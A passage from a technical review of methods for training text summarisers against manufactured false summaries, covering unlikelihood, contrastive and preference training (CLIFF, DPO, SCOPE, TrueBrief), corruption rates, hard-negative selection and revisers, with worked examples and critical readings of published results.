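Unlikelihood training began as a cure for repetition. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), a language model that always chose the likeliest next word produced text in which 43% of the phrases were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The remedy adds to the ordinary loss the same penalty that Huang, Yan and colleagues later applied to marked errors:

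L = −log p(*y*ₜ) − α Σ log(1 − p(*c*)),

where *y*ₜ is the correct next word, *c* runs over the words to avoid and α is the weight of the penalty.

The same paper derives how the penalty changes a training step. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, and each step pushes the scores up or down. Model B from the first section gave "Bradford" a probability of 0.30 as the first word of the tram summary. If "Bradford" is the only word to avoid and α is 1, the pushes are:

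| First word | Probability | Ordinary loss | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.66 |
| Councillors | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Bradford | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 |

The ordinary loss pushes down the score of every word except the correct one, in proportion to the word's probability. The penalty doubles the push against "Bradford" and nearly halves the push against "Councillors", so the model learns that "Bradford" is the worse of the two.

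For this to work, someone has to know which word is wrong. Cao and Wang tested a cruder version that penalises every word of a negative *y*′:

L = −Σₜ log(1 − p(*y*′ₜ | *y*′₁, …, *y*′ₜ₋₁, *x*)).

In "Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study", only "Bradford" is wrong, but the penalty also applies to the other seven words. The penalty can be larger for these correct words because they are easier to predict. If the model gives "council" a probability of 0.95 after "Bradford", the loss on "council" is −log(1 − 0.95), or 3.00, while the loss on "Bradford" is 0.36.

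Words before the error are a bigger problem. Suppose the negative is "Leeds council approved £310,000 for a tram study". Its first three words match the reference, so the ordinary loss raises their probabilities while the penalty lowers them. With one such negative per reference and equal weights, the total loss on "Leeds" is −log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the word. This is smallest when p is 0.5, so training would pull a probability of 0.97 down towards 0.5.

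Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CO2Sum*, ran into similar trouble with a related loss that compares the words of the reference with those of the negative. Most of the words were the same in both, and training on all of them was unstable. They therefore limited the loss to the set *R* of replaced words:

L = max(0, η + (1/|*R*|) Σ [log p(*y*′ᵢ) − log p(*y*ᵢ)]),

where *i* runs over *R* and η is the margin by which the correct word has to win. They measured faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail with QAGS, which asks questions about the names and noun phrases in a summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. BART scored 70.2 with ordinary training, 71.6 with the loss on every word and 73.2 with the loss on replaced words only. With an entity swap, the program has already recorded which words those are.

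### Contrastive training

CLIFF, Cao and Wang's main method, compares whole summaries:

1. Translate the reference into German and back to get a second positive. Keep the paraphrase only if it introduces no new names.
2. Run the positives and negatives through the summariser together with the source. For each summary, average the outputs of the model's last layer over all the tokens and pass the result through a small extra network. This gives one list of numbers, *h*, per summary.
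3. Train the model so that the positives' lists are similar to each other and different from the negatives'.

For two positives with lists *h*₁ and *h*₂, the loss is

L = −log [exp(sim(*h*₁, *h*₂)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*h*₁, *h*ₖ)/τ)],

where *k* runs over all the summaries except the first. The similarity, sim, is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and Cao and Wang set it to 1. They added this loss to the ordinary one with equal weight.

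Suppose the tram reference has a similarity of 0.90 to its paraphrase and 0.95 to the Bradford summary, which shares more of its words. With no other negatives, the loss is 0.72. If training reduces the similarity to the Bradford summary to zero, the loss falls to 0.34.

This loss contains no word probabilities, so it does not directly penalise the correct words in a negative. It can still affect what the model writes indirectly, because the model predicts each word from the same last-layer outputs, but it does not guarantee that "Bradford" will become less likely. Models trained without the extra network wrote more nonsense and repeated themselves more.

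### Which errors teach the most?

Cao and Wang trained BART and PEGASUS with each of their kinds of negative, using both contrastive and unlikelihood training. Besides manufactured errors, they tried using summaries of other articles in the same training batch and the summariser's own outputs as negatives. They kept an output if the first token of a name or number had a probability below a threshold, because they had noticed that models often give invented names a low probability. In the Wayne Rooney summary, for example, BART gave 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was an error, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was true.

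Their main measure was QuestEval, which writes questions about the source and the summary and checks whether each text can answer the questions about the other. They also report ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference, allowing gaps. These are the results for BART on XSum, out of 100:

| Negatives | QuestEval, contrastive | QuestEval, unlikelihood | ROUGE-L, contrastive |
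| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 33.09 | 33.09 | 37.14 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | – | 36.76 |
| FactCC's edits | 33.15 | 32.93 | 36.72 |
| Entity swaps (SwapEnt) | 33.30 | 32.90 | 35.60 |
| Masked entities (MaskEnt) | 33.32 | 33.21 | 36.02 |
| Masked relations (MaskRel) | 33.35 | 33.18 | 35.86 |
| Rewritten from an entity (RegenEnt) | 33.15 | 32.41 | 36.32 |
| Rewritten from a relation (RegenRel) | 33.22 | 30.86 | 36.21 |
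| Low-confidence outputs | 33.35 | 32.01 | 36.19 |

Contrastive training had a higher QuestEval score than the other method for all seven kinds of negative tested with both. On CNN/DailyMail it scored higher for five of the seven, which makes 12 of 14 comparisons in total. With PEGASUS it scored higher in 11 of 14.

The kind of error made little difference under contrastive training. The best score was only 0.26 points above that of ordinary training. The gains from both kinds of masking and from low-confidence outputs were statistically significant, but the gain from entity swaps was not. Even using unrelated summaries as negatives gave about a third of the largest gain.

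The evidence for manufactured errors is stronger with PEGASUS on XSum, where training against unrelated summaries raised the score from 32.50 to 32.64 and training against swaps raised it to 33.09. But on CNN/DailyMail, unrelated summaries raised the score from 50.21 to 51.03, and swaps raised it to 51.16. Most of the CNN/DailyMail gain therefore seems to come from contrastive training itself rather than from the manufactured errors.

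Liu, Wu and colleagues found larger differences between kinds of error when they trained BART on CNN/DailyMail with their loss on replaced words. The QAGS score was 70.2 with ordinary training, 70.7 when they replaced random words, 71.2 when they replaced words in noun phrases and 72.2 when they replaced named entities. Their own method scored 72.8. It uses a language model to find the parts of a summary that best predict what comes next in the article, then replaces them with similar words from the article.

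Unlikelihood training sometimes made summaries worse. When the negatives were made by swapping entities, BART's QuestEval score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 50.94 to 49.77, and the share of summaries that FactCC classified as consistent fell from 49% to 32%. The penalty on correct words may contribute to this, but it can't fully explain it, because negatives made by masking entities also keep most of the reference unchanged and did no harm on the same dataset.

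### Are the small gains real?

QuestEval is only loosely related to faithfulness. On the 600 summaries that Cao and Wang labelled by hand, its correlation with the share of words in error was −0.43 for XSum and −0.33 for CNN/DailyMail. A quarter-point change in QuestEval could therefore accompany a larger improvement in faithfulness, or no improvement at all.

The human comparison is easier to interpret. Three judges compared four systems with ordinary BART on 100 articles from each dataset. One of the four left BART's training alone and used the FactCC detector to choose among its candidate summaries. The table gives the share of summaries that the judges found more or less factual than ordinary BART's, and the rest were ties:

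| System | XSum, better | XSum, worse | CNN/DailyMail, better | CNN/DailyMail, worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive, low-confidence outputs | 31.3% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| Contrastive, summaries of other articles | 21.7% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 2.3% |
| Unlikelihood, masked entities | 26.3% | 11.7% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| Choosing with FactCC | 23.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

All four systems beat ordinary BART on both datasets, so the improvements are real even where QuestEval scores barely changed. Choosing with FactCC slightly lowered the QuestEval score on XSum, to 32.95, but the judges preferred its summaries five times as often as BART's.

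On XSum, using the model's own low-confidence summaries as negatives gave the best result. Only one system in this test trained on manufactured errors, using masked entities and unlikelihood training. No one judged the summaries from contrastive training on entity swaps. On CNN/DailyMail, unrelated summaries worked as well as low-confidence ones.

Manufactured errors may still be useful when combined with other negatives. When Cao and Wang trained BART on both swaps and low-confidence outputs, it reached its highest QuestEval scores on both datasets, 33.40 and 51.32. The two sources complement each other because swaps produce intrinsic errors, while low-confidence names are often extrinsic errors.

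The gains on XSum came with a loss of about one point in ROUGE-L. The loss was greater for Liu, Wu and colleagues, whose full method lowered ROUGE-L from 34.6 to 31.4 on XSum and from 41.8 to 40.5 on CNN/DailyMail. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a faithful summary has to differ from a reference that contains an invented detail. But Cao and Wang's judges also rated the summaries from contrastive training with low-confidence negatives less informative than BART's in 13.0% of XSum cases and more informative in only 8.7%. On CNN/DailyMail, where ROUGE-L hardly changed, they rated them more informative more often than less informative.

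### Direct preference optimisation

DPO was designed for training on people's choices between two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to do this without first building a separate model to score the answers. For summaries, the preferred text *y*⁺ can be the reference and the rejected text *y*⁻ a manufactured negative. The loss is

L = −log σ(β [log (p(*y*⁺ | *x*) / p₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (p(*y*⁻ | *x*) / p₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))]),

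where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole summary, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each fraction shows how much training has changed the probability of that summary.

At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Leeds summary and halves that of the Bradford one. The expression in square brackets is then log 4, or 1.39. The loss falls to 0.22 if β is 1, but only to 0.63 if β is 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point, because a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss. Pairs that the model already separates well have less influence on training.

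The usual way to get preference pairs is to have the model write several summaries and ask a judge which is better. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic measures. Pairs that include a manufactured negative don't need a judge, because the negative was made to be false.

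DPO also avoids one problem with unlikelihood training. *TAB-PO* (2026) explains that the two summaries' effects on the words before their first difference cancel exactly. With "Leeds council approved £310,000 for a tram study" as the negative, DPO applies no push to "Leeds council approved". It still lowers the probability of "for a tram study" after "£310,000", although those words are correct.

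However, the loss depends only on the gap in probability between the two summaries, which can widen while both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training the small language model OLMo-1B to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In the paper's analysis, the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two answers similarly. Entity swaps may carry this risk because the two summaries are worded almost identically, and the lost probability could go to a wrong name such as "Sheffield". But similar wording does not always mean similar representations, so the risk needs to be tested on swaps directly.

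*Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds a mathematical reason why the rejected text can dominate training. The loss uses logarithms, so cutting the probability of the Bradford summary from 2% to 1% widens the gap as much as raising that of the Leeds summary from 40% to 80%. The quality of the preferred text also limits what DPO can achieve, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). If an XSum reference contains invented details, DPO trains the model to prefer one unfaithful summary over another.

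### SCOPE: negatives from a model that forgets the source

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, combined DPO with a new way of making negatives. It needs no tagger or masks:

1. Split the training data into two halves and fine-tune a language model on the first half in the ordinary way.
2. For each source in the second half, write a summary one token at a time. Most methods would take every token from the fine-tuned model, but here a random share α of the tokens comes from the original model, which cannot see the source.
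3. Apply DPO, with the reference as the preferred text and the new summary as the rejected one.

In the tram summary, the fine-tuned model might write "Leeds council approved" and the original model might add "plans". The fine-tuned model must then continue from "plans", so one blind choice can lead to further errors. For the summarisation experiments, Duong and colleagues chose α between 0.4 and 0.6 using validation data.

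They tested the method on XSum, on SAMSum (chat conversations) and on PubMed (medical studies). They also adapted CLIFF, with masked relations as negatives, to the same language models. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Dataset | AlignScore, ordinary | AlignScore, CLIFF | AlignScore, SCOPE | ROUGE-L, ordinary | ROUGE-L, SCOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMSum | 80.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
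| XSum | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PubMed | 46.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

SCOPE also raised AlignScore on all three datasets for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Mistral 7B. Across the three models and datasets, CLIFF's effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.3. This suggests CLIFF's small gains with BART do not carry over reliably to larger models. SCOPE and CLIFF also used different negatives, so these results do not show that DPO is better than contrastive training.

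The strongest evidence for SCOPE is from PubMed, where AlignScore rose by 11 points with almost no loss of ROUGE-L. On XSum, ROUGE-L fell by more than seven points, and by nearly twelve for Mistral. Duong and colleagues observed that SCOPE's XSum summaries tend to quote the article directly. Copying is usually faithful, but XSum's reference summaries are not written that way, and automatic measures may score it too highly. AlignScore was also trained partly on negatives made by masking and infilling, so it may be especially good at detecting the kind of error that SCOPE trains a model to avoid.

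One published example shows how misleading the score can be. An article about a Danish footballer gives only the surname Fischer. The ordinary model called the player Nicklas Bendtner, and its summary scored 0.4 out of 100. SCOPE's summary scored 82.7, although it added a first name, "Nicky", and an undisclosed fee, neither of which is in the article as printed.

GPT-4, as a second judge, also favoured SCOPE, rating its summaries more faithful than the ordinary model's in 61% of XSum cases and less faithful in 36%. On PubMed the figures were 75% and 3%. People judged only descriptions of tables, a related task. They preferred SCOPE's in 40% of 125 cases and the ordinary model's in 15%.

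β controls part of the trade-off. In a separate set of runs on XSum, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased ROUGE-L from 30.7 to 33.8 but lowered AlignScore from 65.4 to 59.3. When the negatives were too close to the model's own summaries, Duong and colleagues also saw both probabilities fall, as Razin and colleagues had described, and the model then began to repeat itself.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the problem on XSum comes from its references. When they fine-tuned the same Llama 2 on general instructions instead, it scored 84.7 on XSum, compared with 56.3 for the version trained on XSum's own summaries. SCOPE recovers less than a third of that difference, and it raised the general model's score only to 86.6. The general model's ROUGE-L was just 19.5, so it did not write in XSum's style, but its summaries seem to have been much more faithful.

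### TrueBrief: small models and several negatives

*TrueBrief*, published by researchers at JPMorgan Chase in January 2026, also uses DPO, but makes its negatives by editing references. Two corruptors work in turn:

- **Entity replacement.** A tagger finds the names and numbers in the reference, and a language model supplies a "close but different value" for each. In the tram reference, £4.2m might become £4.5m.
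- **Paraphrasing.** Llama 3.1 rewrites one or more sentences and may add relevant details. It could add that Leeds council had consulted the public.

Like Jing and colleagues' prompts, neither prompt includes the source, so most of the errors are probably extrinsic, although the paper calls the replaced entities intrinsic. The paraphrasing prompt also includes an instruction to preserve the original meaning, so some rewrites may add no errors beyond those from entity replacement.

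The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model. To measure faithfulness, GPT-4o split each summary into statements and counted the share that the source supported:

| Parameters | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

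DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks as models get larger and disappears at 3 billion parameters. The advantage is uncertain even for the smallest model, because DPO's score of 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04, and a fuller table in the same paper lists ordinary fine-tuning at 0.75 instead of 0.73.

The researchers conclude that preference training helps small models most. The measure may partly explain this, because summaries that people had labelled free of hallucinations averaged only 0.97 on it, which left the larger models almost no room to improve. SCOPE's results also suggest that size alone does not explain the gains, since it raised the AlignScore of a 13-billion-parameter model by more than nine points on XSum. That model was much less faithful to begin with, which may matter more than its size.

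*TrueBrief* also compares kinds of error, using the smallest model. Entity replacement alone gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Adding light paraphrasing raised the score to 0.77, but adding heavy paraphrasing left it at 0.71. These differences are not large compared with the variation between runs, but if they are real, changing names and numbers is not enough for DPO.

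Finally, the researchers tested whether several negatives per reference work better than one. They made three versions of each, with one sentence, half the sentences or all of them paraphrased, and changed DPO in three ways to use them:

| Method | How it uses the three negatives | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Uses only one | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
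| Sep-DPO | Makes three separate pairs | 0.74 | – | – |
| Add-DPO | Combines their log-probabilities | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| PL-DPO | Compares the reference with all three at once | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The evidence for the paper's conclusion that "less is more" is weak. Using one negative was never worse than using three, but the gaps are small. The extra negatives also included the heavily paraphrased ones that had not helped in the other experiment, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more negatives from the effect of worse ones.

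## How much to corrupt, and which negatives to keep

Light paraphrasing seemed to give better negatives than heavy paraphrasing in *TrueBrief*, so the amount of corruption may matter as well as the kind. Two settings control the amount. The mask rate is the share of a summary's noun phrases that a program blanks out for a language model to fill. The swap rate is the share of the summary's names and numbers that the program replaces. For example, "Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study" has three noun phrases, one name and one number, so blanking only "a tram study" gives a mask rate of 33%, and replacing only "Leeds" gives a swap rate of 50%.

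A low corruption rate risks wrong labels, because a summary with few swaps may still be true. Suppose each swap independently has a 10% chance of being harmless, meaning that it leaves the summary true. Then 10% of negatives with one swap are mislabelled, compared with 0.01% (0.1⁴) of negatives with four swaps, since all four would have to be harmless.

But a summary with four errors is easier to catch than a summary with one. If a detector has a 50% chance of noticing each error, it misses a one-error summary half the time and a four-error summary only 6% of the time. Once it catches nearly all the negatives in its training data, it has little left to learn from them.

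The figure of 0.01% is also optimistic. If one swap is harmless because the source lists several councils that all funded tram studies, other swaps in the same summary may be harmless too. Raising the swap rate also doesn't reduce the share of wrong labels for a detector trained on word-level labels, because each new name still has a one in ten chance of being correct.

### Too little and too much

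MFMA masks phrases in both the article and the reference before BART fills the gaps. Lee and colleagues tried mask rates from 20% to 100% for each, in steps of 20 points, and trained detectors on the resulting negatives. On FactCC's validation sentences, the best detector came from masking 60% of the phrases in the article and 80% in the reference. Much higher rates gave worse detectors, which they attribute to negatives that were less related to the article. Much lower rates also gave worse detectors, because many of the supposed negatives were nearly identical to the reference.

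They also compared each detector's score with the average BERTScore between its negatives and the original references. Performance peaked at a similarity of about 0.8 and fell on either side, and a curve of that shape explained 74% of the variation. Detectors also did best when four negatives made from the same reference differed moderately from one another. These two results aren't independent, because the mask rates affect both similarity and variety. The 0.8 figure isn't a target for other projects, because BERTScore's values depend on the language model used to calculate it.

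Adams and colleagues read these results as a concave relationship, in which detectors improve as corruption increases and then get worse.

A mask rate means little without the unit it applies to. Lee and colleagues normally masked noun phrases and entities, but they also tried single tokens and whole sentences:

| What the masks cover | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noun phrases and entities | 73.9% | 60.9% |
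| Single tokens | 58.6% | 53.9% |
| Whole sentences | 53.5% | 53.4% |

The figures are balanced accuracies, so the detectors trained with sentence masks did little better than chance. BART can probably restore many single tokens from the surrounding words, but it has almost no information from which to restore a missing sentence.

Duong and colleagues found a similar middle range when training generators with SCOPE. Their noise level, α, is the share of tokens that come from a model that can't see the source. They varied it on ToTTo, a dataset of tables with one-sentence descriptions, and saw three outcomes:

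| Noise level | Effect of DPO training |
| --- | --- |
| Low | The model lowered the probability of the reference along with that of the negative, and its text became repetitive |
| About 0.5 | The reference kept its probability while the negative lost some, and faithfulness improved most |
| High | The model separated the two easily and ended up much as it was after ordinary fine-tuning |

They report similar patterns for summaries. For all three of their models, they settled on 0.4 for PubMed and 0.5 for XSum, though they searched only between 0.4 and 0.6. Too little noise is the more serious mistake here because it damages the model, while too much wastes the training.

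*TrueBrief* gives another reason to avoid heavy corruption in DPO. If the negative differs too much from the reference in style, the model can learn to prefer the reference's style without becoming more faithful. Mixing lightly and heavily paraphrased negatives gave a faithfulness score of 0.74, halfway between the scores for each kind alone, but these are small differences between single scores.

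### Sixty negatives and room for two

Adams and colleagues' 2023 study asked which negatives to keep once a program has made plenty. They trained summarisers on three collections of long scientific and medical texts:

| Dataset | Source | Reference | Training examples | Average source length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical | Notes on a hospital stay, from MIMIC-III | The doctor's account of the stay | 41,705 | 8,175 tokens |
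| Chemistry | Research paper | Its abstract | 115,956 | 5,364 tokens |
| Biomedical | Research paper | Its abstract | 119,924 | 3,092 tokens |

Each reference had 60 negatives, ten from each of six settings. One setting masked 25% of the noun phrases and another masked 75%. The other four swapped 50% or 100% of the entities, drawing replacements either from the source or from the whole collection. The positives were the reference and five paraphrases by GPT-3. The texts were so long that only four summaries fitted in the graphics card's memory at once, so each training example could use only two negatives and two positives.

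To see how unfaithful the negatives were, Adams and colleagues matched each summary sentence with up to five sentences from the source. A model trained to check scientific claims then estimated the probability that those sentences supported it. These are the averages:

| Summary | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
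| 25% masked | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 75% masked | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 50% swapped, from the source | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 100% swapped, from the source | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 50% swapped, from the collection | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 100% swapped, from the collection | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

On the two sets of research papers, higher corruption rates lowered the score, and swaps lowered it more than masks did. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of swaps, but the score may also be a poor measure of fluent errors. Replacing every name and number in a chemistry abstract must make most of its claims false, yet the score fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. Copying also seems to raise the score. The fine-tuned summariser's own abstracts, which copy much more from the paper, scored 0.85, well above the references.

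On the clinical data, every kind of summary scored 0.52, so the measure can't tell a reference from a thoroughly corrupted version of it.

The table can't be used to compare swaps from the source with swaps from the collection on the clinical and chemistry data, because the figures for the two are identical. The paper's figures for overlap with the reference and for copying are identical too. Two separate sets of random swaps would be unlikely to match so closely, so they may have been pooled, or one set of results may have been repeated.

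### Which two to keep

Adams and colleagues tested nine ways of choosing the four summaries. One of them, called Hard, keeps the negatives that the summariser finds most probable and the positives that it finds least probable. Easy does the opposite. They measured how probable a summary is by its average log-probability per token,

(1/*L*) Σₜ log p(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *x*),

where *L* is the number of tokens in the summary, *s*ₜ is token number *t* and *x* is the source. Suppose that a summariser gives "Bradford" a probability of 0.04 as the first word of the tram summary and "Sheffield" a probability of 0.0001. If the other seven words are equally probable in both summaries and each word is one token, the Bradford summary's average is higher by (log 400)/8, or 0.75. Hard would keep the Bradford summary, and Easy would keep the Sheffield one.

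They used each selection to train PRIMERA, a summariser for long documents, with the same contrastive loss as CLIFF. The results combine the support score with two other automatic measures of faithfulness. Zero means no change from ordinary fine-tuning, and 1 would be an improvement of one standard deviation:

| Summaries kept | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
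| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Least varied wording | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Smallest gap in faithfulness score | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| Copied positives, reworded negatives | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Average faithfulness scores | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.169 | 0.122 |
| Most varied wording | 0.290 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.121 |
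| Largest gap in faithfulness score | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

The Hard strategy had the best average and Easy the worst. (The paper's text gives Easy's average as −0.083, but its table shows that the minus sign is a mistake.) Adams and colleagues conclude that contrastive training works best when it surprises the model, meaning that the model had considered the negatives about as likely as the positives. Strategies with a smaller average gap in log-probability between positives and negatives before this training tended to produce more faithful summarisers. The correlation was −0.91 on the chemistry papers and weaker on the other datasets.

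Hard's lead also comes mostly from chemistry. On the biomedical papers it did slightly worse than choosing at random, and on the clinical data it did no better than Easy. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference between the top two averages, 0.179 and 0.170, is too small to rank them. The second-best strategy kept two negatives worded much like each other, and two similar positives. It beat the strategy that kept the most varied wording, although Adams and colleagues had expected variety to help.

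On average, negatives close to the positives worked better, by both measures of closeness. Hard beat Easy, and small gaps in faithfulness score beat large ones. This fits the idea that subtle errors are the most useful.

One improbable name hardly changes the average over an abstract of about 200 tokens, so Hard probably favours negatives with few changes or very natural ones. Such subtle negatives are also the most likely to be true by accident, and the study does not report how many of the chosen negatives were false.

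Likely negatives may suit contrastive training better than DPO. The same study also trained PRIMERA to write summaries closer to the reference, using a loss that ranks the model's own outputs by their probability. This training worked better when the model already ranked the outputs roughly correctly. Adams and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss may explain the difference, because the ranking loss changes word probabilities directly and the contrastive loss does not. DPO also changes them directly, and SCOPE's training failed when its negatives were too close to the model's own text.

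### Fewer errors or shorter abstracts?

To check the automatic scores, four of the paper's authors with doctorates in chemistry-related fields marked errors in abstracts of 25 chemistry papers. (An appendix gives the number as 50.) They compared the ordinary fine-tuned summariser, the one trained with Hard, and a third trained to match the references more closely. They also ranked the three abstracts of each paper by how well they captured its main points, with 1 as the best:

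| Summariser | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | All errors | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| Trained to match references | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Trained with Hard | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Training with Hard reduced errors per abstract by about 40%, while relevance fell only slightly. That reduction is large given that the summariser's automatic score rose by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

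Some of Hard's advantage in faithfulness may come from writing shorter summaries. In the one set of abstracts that the paper prints, Hard's is about half as long as the other two, and according to the comments on it, its brevity limits the number of errors. Across the experiments, longer summaries tended to have lower faithfulness scores (correlation −0.75). Errors per sentence would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't report them.

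Adams and colleagues claim to have found trends, not causes, because each strategy changes several things at once. For example, the Hard strategy changes the positives as well as the negatives, and probable summaries tend to copy more from the source. The experiment does not show which mask rate or swap rate is best for training a summariser, because no strategy used only lightly or only heavily corrupted negatives.

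### Starting with the easy ones

Researchers can also grade negatives by how many judges they fool. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, did this for models that fill gaps in computer code. They had large language models write plausible but wrong code, such as calls to functions that don't exist, and asked three other models whether each piece was correct. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each level of difficulty and counted how often it reproduced the programmer's own code exactly:

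| Share of judges fooled | Exact matches |
| --- | --- |
| Low | 32.7% |
| Medium | 37.4% |
| High | 37.7% |

This is only weak evidence for using hard negatives. The model trained on the correct code alone, so the wrong code was used only to find gaps where mistakes are easy to make. With 16,589 examples per level, the three results were within a point of each other. All three scores in the table are also below the 42.8% the model scored before this training.

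Instead of choosing one level of difficulty, researchers can start with easy examples and move on to harder ones, an approach called curriculum learning. Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, tried it with DPO to train small Llama 3.2 models as detectors of false answers. They used 17,000 pairs of true and false answers from HaluEval and from MedHallu, a similar collection of medical questions. The procedure was:

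1. Use the MiniCheck detector to estimate the probability that the source supports each false answer.
2. Discard false answers with a probability below 0.25, which are too easy.
3. Sort the rest from lowest to highest, so that the most convincing come last.
4. Train on them in that order.

The table compares the F1 scores, out of 100, with those from choosing the negatives at random:

| Detector | Test | Random | Easy to hard |
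| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | MedHallu | 52.8 | 66.4 |
| 1 billion parameters | HaluEval | 44.6 | 61.1 |
| 3 billion parameters | MedHallu | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| 3 billion parameters | HaluEval | 63.1 | 75.3 |

The smaller detector's gains mean little. Even with the curriculum, its accuracy was only 52.7% on MedHallu and 46.8% on HaluEval. About half the answers in the MedHallu test are false, so flagging every answer as false would give an F1 of about 67, slightly higher than the detector's. The larger detector's results are more meaningful because its accuracy was 78.2% on MedHallu and 76.7% on HaluEval. However, the paper describes the alternative to the curriculum as random selection, and it is unclear whether that version also discarded the easiest answers. If it didn't, the two versions differed in more than the order of their training examples.

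Pandit and colleagues also tested which answers to keep. Keeping the easiest ones lowered the larger detector's average F1 from 75.6 to 74.3. Discarding the most convincing ones instead, those with a probability above 0.75, lowered it to 71.4. The second result is reassuring, because answers that MiniCheck scores as well supported might be true, and if many of them had been, discarding them should have helped.

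Two studies outside summarisation also favour training on easy examples before hard ones. *Negative Matters* (2025) reports that this order worked better for training text embeddings than the reverse order, a random order or any of four fixed levels of difficulty. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) compares the same order with its reverse for models that describe images. When training started with the hardest examples, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object was 10.0% after the hard stage and rose to 12.3% by the end. Finishing with easy examples seems to have undone some of the benefit of the hard ones. This supports putting hard examples last, but not necessarily starting with easy ones.

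Pandit and colleagues tested only question answering, and no study seems to have tried this order with swapped or infilled summaries. It would be simple to try with swaps, since a program can record how many it makes in each summary. Training could begin with four-swap negatives and end with one-swap negatives, but the final stage would then have the most mislabelled examples.

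## Training revisers

A summariser trained against negatives still makes mistakes, and many references contain mistakes of their own. A reviser repairs such text afterwards. It has to learn from pairs of faulty and corrected text, and every manufactured error supplies one. Researchers simply reverse the corruption, so that the false summary becomes the input and the original becomes the answer. For the tram story, the reviser reads the source and "Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study", and learns to write "Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study". The loss is

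L = −Σₜ log p(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *s*′, *d*),

where *s*ₜ is word number *t* of the original summary, *s*′ is the corrupted summary and *d* is the source. This is the ordinary loss for a summariser with one extra input. Seven of the eight words are the same in both summaries, so a model that just copies its input already gets most of the answer right.

Nikolov, Calmanovici and Hahnloser (2019), in *Summary Refinement through Denoising*, used this reversal to remove repetition. In one method, they repeated a random sentence at the end of a reference summary and trained a model to restore the original. On the output of a simple summariser, the model cut the average overlap between a sentence and the rest of the summary from 52% to 28%. A rule that deleted near-duplicate sentences did slightly better, at 27%. Factual errors are harder to remove because no such rule can find them.

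### Undoing swaps

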